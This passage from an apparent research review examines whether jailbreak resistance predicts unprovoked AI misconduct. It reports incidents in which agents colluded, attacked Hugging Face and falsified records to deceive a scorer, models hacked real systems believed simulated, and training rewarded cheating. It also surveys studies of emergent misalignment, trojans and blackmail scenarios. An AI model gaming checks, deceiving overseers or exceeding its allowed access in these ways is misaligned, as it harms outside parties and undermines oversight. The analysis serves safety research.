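The agents were working on ExploitGym, the set of hacking exercises that OpenAI later adapted for its planted-flag test. Each agent had to break into an assigned target through one specified weakness, and its instructions said other methods would fail. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents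 involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored. They had already worked out how to produce the flags they were supposed to capture, but they believed that a scorer would also read the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. They hoped to find clues about this scorer at Hugging Face. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so they could have passed by handing in the flags.

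METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and the system found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that attacking outside infrastructure was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. But one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none of them alerted anyone.

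No outsider provoked the attack, but the agents pressured each other. Some asked others to risk failing their own tasks for the benefit of the group. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate in certain settings, so an agent may have treated these requests as legitimate instructions.

OpenAI ran the models without the filters that normally block hacking, because it wanted to measure their full ability. The models also lacked the instructions and automatic review that OpenAI's products use. In OpenAI's later preliminary tests, according to its technical report, its products' instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure during these exercises.

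Two features of the exercise made cheating more likely. Of the 898 tasks, 198 were ones that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. OpenAI also let some agents reason far more than its customers can, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join the others.

OpenAI's review found that the models' training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. During the training runs that contributed to the research model, cheating became more common, as did attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems for tools the agent was not supposed to use.

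OpenAI says that meeting other agents through an improvised channel took the models outside their usual training distribution. But it also found that agents had occasionally used such channels during training, and that training had reinforced this behavior, so the situation was less new to the research model than it first appears.

The episode also bears on whether people would notice a dangerous change soon enough, which Krakovna and colleagues treat as a separate part of the sharp left turn. In late June an alert led OpenAI's staff to related activity in an earlier run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own systems until July 19. People regained control, but more slowly than one would hope.

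### Real targets mistaken for simulated ones

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs from its own security tests. It found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems, affecting three organizations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

The models' task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told them that the environment was simulated and had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the company running the tests. Anthropic had left out the filters and monitoring that protect its public products, but the models had been through safety training, and no attacker was involved.

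Three different models were responsible, and they responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognized that the system was real, and it never stopped for that reason. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026.
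- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. When it concluded that the company had no connection with the exercise, it stopped of its own accord.

Anthropic says these incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had false information and were doing what the exercise asked. OpenAI, however, says its agents' actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Anthropic clearly stands to benefit from its interpretation, but false information does explain much of what happened. The cause is therefore extrinsic under Shah and colleagues' test, and the harm would not count as misalignment.

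That defence doesn't cover the runs in which Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real company. It is also weaker for Mythos 5, which considered the correct explanation and rejected it on poor grounds. Like the reasoning models that Yong and Bach studied, Mythos 5 recognized a problem and then found a reason to continue. Anthropic concedes that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed about its surroundings.

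Only the newest of the three models stopped. Anthropic says this fits the idea that more advanced models respond better, but warns against concluding much from three isolated incidents. The models also faced different situations, and even the newest broke into a system before it stopped.

Between July 25 and 28, 2026, AISI ran a test in which agents acted against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. The agents' task was to solve two cybersecurity challenges. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the conditions as deliberately permissive, with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical report as saying that the attempts failed and that AISI knows of no resulting harm. But Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the agents' activity showed signs of possible deception and was more severe than AISI had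 expected.

Here nobody had falsely told the agents that they were offline. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that AISI listed five possible contributing factors, including that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. That may explain some of the behaviour, but it is a poor excuse. A person taking a hacking exam would not need to be told to leave strangers alone, and a model whose safety training had generalized well shouldn't need to be told either.

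Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. Without knowing how many times each model was run, we can't conclude that Mythos 5 was more likely to misbehave.

### Sorting the cases

No account describes anyone retraining a model between its safety training and its failure, so none of these cases resembles the retraining experiments. The cases vary more on the other two sorting questions and in their likely causes.

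| Case | Was someone searching for the failure? | Was the situation new? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's antisemitic remarks | Perhaps some users | Partly: the instruction was new | Excessive obedience, or a problem in the underlying model |
| Conversations that feed delusions | Generally no | Perhaps only in length | Rewarded flattery, or safeguards that weaken |
| Overselling and cheating on hard work | No | Partly: the work was longer and harder than usual | Flawed rewards and some lack of ability |
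| Break-in at Hugging Face | No | Partly: training had included similar behaviour | Flawed rewards, made worse by impossible tasks |
| Anthropic's three incidents | No | Yes: real systems in a supposed simulation | False information, and excuses for continuing |
| AISI's runs | No | Unclear | Unclear |

Most of these failures were spontaneous, in that nobody was trying to cause them. The security tests fit this description less well, because the testers had asked for hacking and had removed filters that would have blocked it. As with AISI's later simulation, that isn't adversarial removal, but customers should see less of this behaviour.

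### What incident reports leave out

To calculate a failure rate from incidents, we need to know how many times the same failure could have happened, and this can vary enormously with the group we choose. Only a small share of the tens of thousands of agents in OpenAI's test joined the attack on Hugging Face, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing did. Many agents in the full test never found the board, while those 533 had all already joined an unauthorized group.

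Anthropic's total is more exact but no easier to use. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but in most of the runs the model probably never came across a real system it could attack. We would need to know the number of runs in which it did to estimate how often a model attacks a real system when it has the chance. Greenblatt gives no total for his own work.

Incident reports also rarely include a comparison group. It would help to know whether a less capable model would have attacked Hugging Face, or whether the research model would have if every task had been solvable. OpenAI's later experiments with its product instructions are a partial comparison, but they cover only one safeguard. METR did not examine whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded that question.

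The record of an incident is usually incomplete as well. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that the agents had falsified while testing ways to deceive the scorer. METR found only small and obvious falsifications, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI could remove confidential information before publication, though METR says the removals, except those it points out, left out nothing important to its conclusions.

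Finding the cause would require more access than METR had. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough investigations, researchers would remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed, which would help show whether a model had learned it from a flawed reward.

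The known cases also include only incidents that someone noticed. Anthropic's earliest known case dates from April 2026, but the company found it only in July, when it searched for such incidents. Neither of the two affected organizations it was able to contact had noticed the intrusion.

### When training taught the behaviour

Greenblatt mainly blames the way developers reward models in reinforcement learning. If a grader can't distinguish finished work from work that only looks finished, a model can score well by skipping the difficult parts and not mentioning it. Training then reinforces both behaviors. OpenAI found cheating that had been rewarded in its research model, which is more direct evidence of the same mechanism because OpenAI could examine the training itself.

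On this explanation, the models applied what they had learned, but the lesson was bad. Strictly speaking, their alignment did not fail to generalize, so such cases don't support the thesis. More accurate grading should help with the failures that Greenblatt describes, but it would not have helped the CoinRun agent, whose reward was already correct.

A defender of the thesis could reply that flawed rewards are part of the argument. As work becomes harder to check, the rewards that shape a system's goals become less reliable, but the system can keep getting more capable. This fits Greenblatt's impression that models are improving faster at making their work seem good than at doing good work, especially where checking is difficult.

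This reply is partly right. Both worries rest on the premise that training corrects abilities more reliably than goals, and the evidence of flawed rewards supports that premise. But if flawed rewards are the main problem, models should misbehave most on work that is hard to check, even when it is familiar, whereas if poor generalization is the main problem, they should misbehave most in unfamiliar situations, even when the results are easy to check. Greenblatt's tasks were unusual and hard to check, so his experience can't show which is the main problem. He says poor generalization may also contribute, and he isn't sure how much of the misbehaviour would remain if developers fixed the rewards in their current training tasks.

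The break-in at Hugging Face gives the thesis somewhat more support. OpenAI describes agents being rewarded for cheating inside its own training systems, where they got round obstacles to finish tasks. In July the same habit carried over to an attack on an outside company, but restraint mostly did not, even in agents that recognized the attack was out of scope. This resembles the asymmetry the thesis describes. However, if OpenAI's product instructions can reduce such behaviour 100-fold, the models had learned some restraint and needed a reminder to apply it. They were also trying to pass the test they had been given rather than pursuing a lasting goal of their own.

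Flawed rewards could still lead to a system with such a goal. Greenblatt points out that companies will prefer training methods whose models behave well with customers. If cheating still earns reward during training, this preference will favour models that cheat in training and behave well elsewhere. A model with a hidden long-term goal would have reason to do that, because doing what training rewards would protect its goal from correction. Greenblatt adds that other kinds of model would also fit this pattern, and he doesn't think the models he used were scheming in this way.

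He gives about a 70% chance that the behaviour he saw will be much rarer within a year on comparable work, and about a 45% chance that it will be almost gone. He expects it to last longest on problems where human experts disagree about what a good answer is. If that happens, flawed rewards will look like the main cause. The claim that capabilities outrun alignment would gain more support if developers fixed the grading and models still began to cheat whenever they met something unfamiliar.

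## Studies that compare attacks with unprovoked failures

Researchers can attack a model whenever they like, but they have to wait or search for an unprovoked failure. It would therefore be useful if weakness under attack predicted unprovoked failures. Checking this requires measuring both in the same models. Betley and colleagues did this in 2025, when they compared models that had stopped refusing harmful requests with models that had begun to behave badly without being asked.

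### Insecure code and lost refusals

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. On subjects unrelated to code, the resulting models said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not develop it.

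The comparison with attacks comes from a second control group of "jailbroken" models, trained on data in which 98% of the answers were harmless and 2% complied with a harmful request. According to the blogger yongzx's summary in *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"*, the insecure-code models were more likely than the jailbroken ones to refuse harmful requests, but less safe overall in tests that also covered innocent questions, deception and unethical ways of earning a reward.

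These results suggest that refusing harmful requests and behaving well when unprovoked are at least partly separate properties, because the models that lost more of one lost less of the other. A test that contained only harmful requests would have ranked the insecure-code models as the safer group.

The two groups were also trained on different proportions of bad data. Every answer in the insecure-code data was flawed, while only one in 50 answers in the jailbreak data was harmful. A larger share of harmful answers might have affected the jailbroken models' behavior more broadly. Fine-tuning had also changed the weights of both groups, so neither failed spontaneously in the strict sense. The experiment is evidence about whether a model can have one of the two properties without the other, but it doesn't measure how often an unmodified model turns hostile.

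### Models that never learned to refuse

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison. It tested a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which had never been trained to refuse requests, on 44 prompts, such as a bored user's greeting or a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. The model scored 7% for misalignment. Its bad answers were of a few narrow kinds, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and it showed no general hostility.

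Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned both this model and the ordinary GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Both became broadly misaligned to a similar degree. After training on wrong car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Refusal training had neither caused the misalignment nor protected against it.

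The result was different under reinforcement learning. When Wang and colleagues rewarded two versions of OpenAI's o3-mini for bad answers, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. They suggest that a model's starting behaviour matters more when it learns from its own answers than when it copies someone else's. Safety training may therefore give some protection against bad conduct under reinforcement learning, which is also the kind of training that rewarded cheating at OpenAI. When Wang and colleagues rewarded cheating on real coding tasks, their models deceived more and sabotaged oversight more, but did not become broadly misaligned.

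Kabir and Tiganj removed refusals from their models in three ways, then tested them on truthfulness and social bias as well as harmful requests. All three methods made the models comply with almost all the harmful requests, but their effects on truthfulness and social bias varied much more.

| | Truthfulness, Qwen | Social bias, Qwen | Truthfulness, Llama | Social bias, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
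| Original model | 62.9 | 77.2 | 55.0 | 64.1 |
| Direct editing | 60.2 | 79.8 | 50.8 | 62.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 60.0 | 75.9 | 45.0 | 49.1 |
| Supervised training | 45.9 | 44.7 | 41.4 | 38.0 |

Higher scores are better. Direct editing removed the refusals and changed little else, as did reinforcement learning in Qwen. Llama lost 10 to 15 points under reinforcement learning, so the damage can extend beyond refusals. The supervised models scored lowest, but they had also lost much of their general ability. These tests measure what a model says about facts and social groups, not how it would act with email access and a deadline.

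### Bad conduct with the refusals intact

The opposite combination also occurs. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice and reproduced emergent misalignment on eight harmless questions. The model had started to give harmful answers to these questions, but it showed no strong sign of misalignment on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the change.

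Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tested whether the weights a model uses to produce harmful answers can be separated from those it needs for other tasks. They scored each weight W by W × ∂L/∂W, where L is lower when the model is more likely to produce a given harmful answer. Setting a weight with a negative score to zero should make that answer less likely. They set to zero the weights that mattered most for harmful answers, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. Removing about one weight in 100,000, or fewer, sharply reduced what jailbreaks could extract and left most other abilities in place.

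The same removal did not reduce emergent misalignment, the broad misalignment that appeared when Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned models on bad medical, sporting or financial advice. Removing a different small set of weights before fine-tuning did reduce it, often even when the researchers had identified those weights from one kind of bad advice and then trained on another. The models still learned to give the bad advice, but the misalignment spread less to other subjects.

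This is the most direct evidence that the two failures depend on different parts of a model. But Orgad and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restores a pruned model's ability to produce harmful answers. Training on bad advice might have rebuilt some of what they removed, in which case the first pruning would look irrelevant only because its effect was temporary. The second pruning survived the same training, which makes this explanation less likely. The models had 8 to 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may be organized differently.

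There is also some evidence that the two kinds of failure are connected. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning models rewarded for giving bad advice sometimes adopted other personas in their chain of thought, including "DAN", the persona from a well-known jailbreak. If a role-play jailbreak and bad training data can both produce the same persona, the two failures share at least one mechanism.

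### How robust the insecure-code result is

The effect replicates, but not in every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that training GPT-4o on insecure code raised deception by 23.1 percentage points and misalignment on a general test by 13.4. But of 12 open models, only the two very large ones, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed the effect consistently.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment scores after insecure-code training in all four model families tested, two from OpenAI and two from Alibaba. Those models are large too, so the results are compatible. But size can't be the whole explanation, because other researchers, using different data, have produced emergent misalignment in models with only half a billion parameters.

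*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also finds that models that started out better aligned deteriorated more (r = −0.60), even after correcting for model size. That may mean good behaviour is more fragile in the best-behaved models, but their scores also had more room to drop.

Rao and colleagues question how much the experiments show about lasting change. In their first runs, 40 examples of good financial advice cured the misaligned model, and later bad advice did not make it relapse. But they then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when they matched the lengths, the model could relapse. This weakens claims about cures more than it weakens the difference between refusals and conduct, which doesn't depend on how long the damage lasts.

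The tests of behavior are also small. As yongzx points out, Betley and colleagues used 56 innocent questions, and Wang and colleagues used 44. A language model usually grades the answers, and the questions call for opinions or advice rather than action.

### Predicting one attack from another

Researchers have more often studied whether one kind of attack predicts another. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to estimate how a model would fare against prompts that nobody has invented yet. They used eight methods to suppress knowledge of dangerous biology in one Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which gave them 65 versions. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, which alters the model's weights or internal activity.

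In 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. Che and colleagues then tried a prompt attack that AISI had kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning did at least as well in 60 of the 65. An evaluator could therefore treat the fine-tuning result as a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might achieve. The results of some gentler forms of tampering, such as fine-tuning on harmless text, also predicted which versions would be more vulnerable to prompt attacks.

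The prediction held up less well elsewhere. In a smaller experiment on refusals, with nine models, Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between tampering and the standard prompt attacks. Nine models are too few to rule one out, because a measured correlation of zero would be compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.66 to 0.66. When they replaced the biology test with one from AISI, most kinds of tampering added little to what the first test already predicted. They conclude that tampering can be informative about new attacks even when it doesn't help predict results on new tasks.

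All of these measurements concern what someone can extract from a model by trying. A prompt attack and a fine-tuning attack can both succeed because the knowledge is still in the weights. The experiment doesn't measure whether a model would misuse that knowledge unasked. If the prediction weakens when only the biology questions change, there is little reason to extend it to situations with no attacker.

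### Hardening against failures nobody has listed

Another approach is to make a model resist attacks and then see whether it handles other problems better. In ordinary adversarial training, developers attack the model's inputs and train it to answer correctly anyway. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, attacked the model's internal activity instead. If f is the first part of the network and g the rest, they chose the weights that minimize the sum, over all training examples, of

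max L(g(f(x) + δ), y), with δ no larger than ε

x is the input, y the right answer, L the error, and δ the disturbance within the limit ε that increases the error most. The hope is that disturbing the inside of the network can set off a failure even if nobody knows which input would cause that failure.

Casper and colleagues tested latent training on an image classifier, a text classifier and Llama 2. They planted trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a model give a chosen wrong output. They then trained the models further without showing them the triggers, and tested them on the trojans. They also tested the two classifiers on new kinds of attack. Latent training usually balanced normal accuracy and resistance better than ordinary adversarial training did. The advantage was large for some image tests but only about 1% for the text classifier. For Llama 2, latent training removed trojans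 better than ordinary adversarial training with one dataset and worse with another.

Some attempts to harden the models had the opposite effect. Ordinary adversarial training made the image classifier more vulnerable to several new attacks, and some settings of either method made Llama's trojans more entrenched.

The failures were unforeseen only in that the training did not include them. People had planted every trojan and designed every attack. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks or look for unprovoked misconduct, so their results support hardening as a defence against new attackers but leave open whether it also makes a model behave better when nobody is attacking it.

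### What happened in image recognition

Image recognition researchers have compared attacks with unprovoked failures across many models, with discouraging results. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 classifiers on artificial changes, such as blur, fog effects and deliberate attacks, and on natural ones, such as new photographs collected by the same method as the original test set.

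They first had to separate robustness from general skill. Suppose that one classifier falls from 80% to 75% on new photographs and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate, but only because it started higher. Taori and colleagues therefore defined effective robustness as

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

where acc₁ is accuracy on the original test, acc₂ is accuracy on the new one, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy that an ordinary classifier with the same original score would have on the new test. A classifier with ρ above zero copes with the change better than its skill alone would predict.

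Across classifiers, effective robustness to artificial corruption correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on the fresh photographs. Effective robustness to deliberate attacks barely predicted robustness on the photographs, with a correlation of −0.05. Ford and colleagues had found a close link between attacks and random noise, and Taori and colleagues' data are consistent with that, but noise is itself an artificial change.

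One exception was video, where classifiers trained against attacks gave more consistent answers across neighbouring frames that look alike to a person. The differences between such frames are the natural change most similar to a small attack. These classifiers were still less accurate on average on the difficult frames than comparable classifiers without such training. The only measure that helped with several natural changes was training on much larger and more varied data, and it helped only a little and not in every case.

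Image classifiers have no goals or refusals, so these numbers don't apply to chatbots. But the method is still useful for language models, because more capable models may differ from weaker ones on tests of both attacks and unprovoked failures for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Comparing language models with each other

None of these studies reports how resistance to jailbreaks correlates with unprovoked misconduct across language models from different developers. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra covers both, but it mainly compares a few of OpenAI's own models, which are too few and too closely related to establish a correlation.

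Comparing results from separate experiments gives weak evidence at most. Bisconti and colleagues' story jailbreaks worked much less often on Anthropic's models than on Google's, but in Lynch and colleagues' best-known scenario, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, the jailbreak results are averages over several models, and nearly every run of the blackmail scenario ended in attempted blackmail, so it can't show much about differences between models.

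Jailbreak scores can also vary widely for the same attack. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that, across seven models and three kinds of attack, the success rate depended heavily on the model's state when the attack arrived, for instance on the preceding context. Tests of misconduct can rank models differently too. Astra looked better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's planted-flag test but worse in AISI's simulation.

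Unstable scores can hide a real relationship. By a standard formula, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by √(R₁R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures. Reliability ranges from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (perfect consistency). If both reliabilities are 0.5, a true correlation of 1 would appear as 0.5.

A study would need about 30 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and about 85 for a correlation of 0.3. The models should come from several developers, and testers should switch off any separate safety filters.

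Each model would face the same attacks in several states, and testers would record the number of tries as well as whether the attack finally succeeded. Each model would also do a broad sample of long, realistic tasks, some familiar and some not, in which nobody asks for harm. Testers should count attempted as well as completed misconduct, and should choose the attacks and tasks without looking at how particular models fail. Taori and colleagues included a set of photographs selected because one older classifier had got them wrong, and newer classifiers improved on that set unusually fast.

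The analysis should then remove the effect of general ability from both scores before comparing them, as Taori and colleagues did. It should also compare models from the same developer, because a company that works hard on safety may improve both scores without either one affecting the other.

Researchers could test whether training a model to resist jailbreaks also reduces its unprovoked failures. They could give one copy that training, leave another alone, and set both the same tasks without attacking either. They could also test the reverse with the two versions of o3 from Apollo Research and OpenAI's experiment, in which anti-scheming training greatly reduced covert actions. Trying new jailbreaks on both versions would show whether that training also made o3 more resistant to attack.
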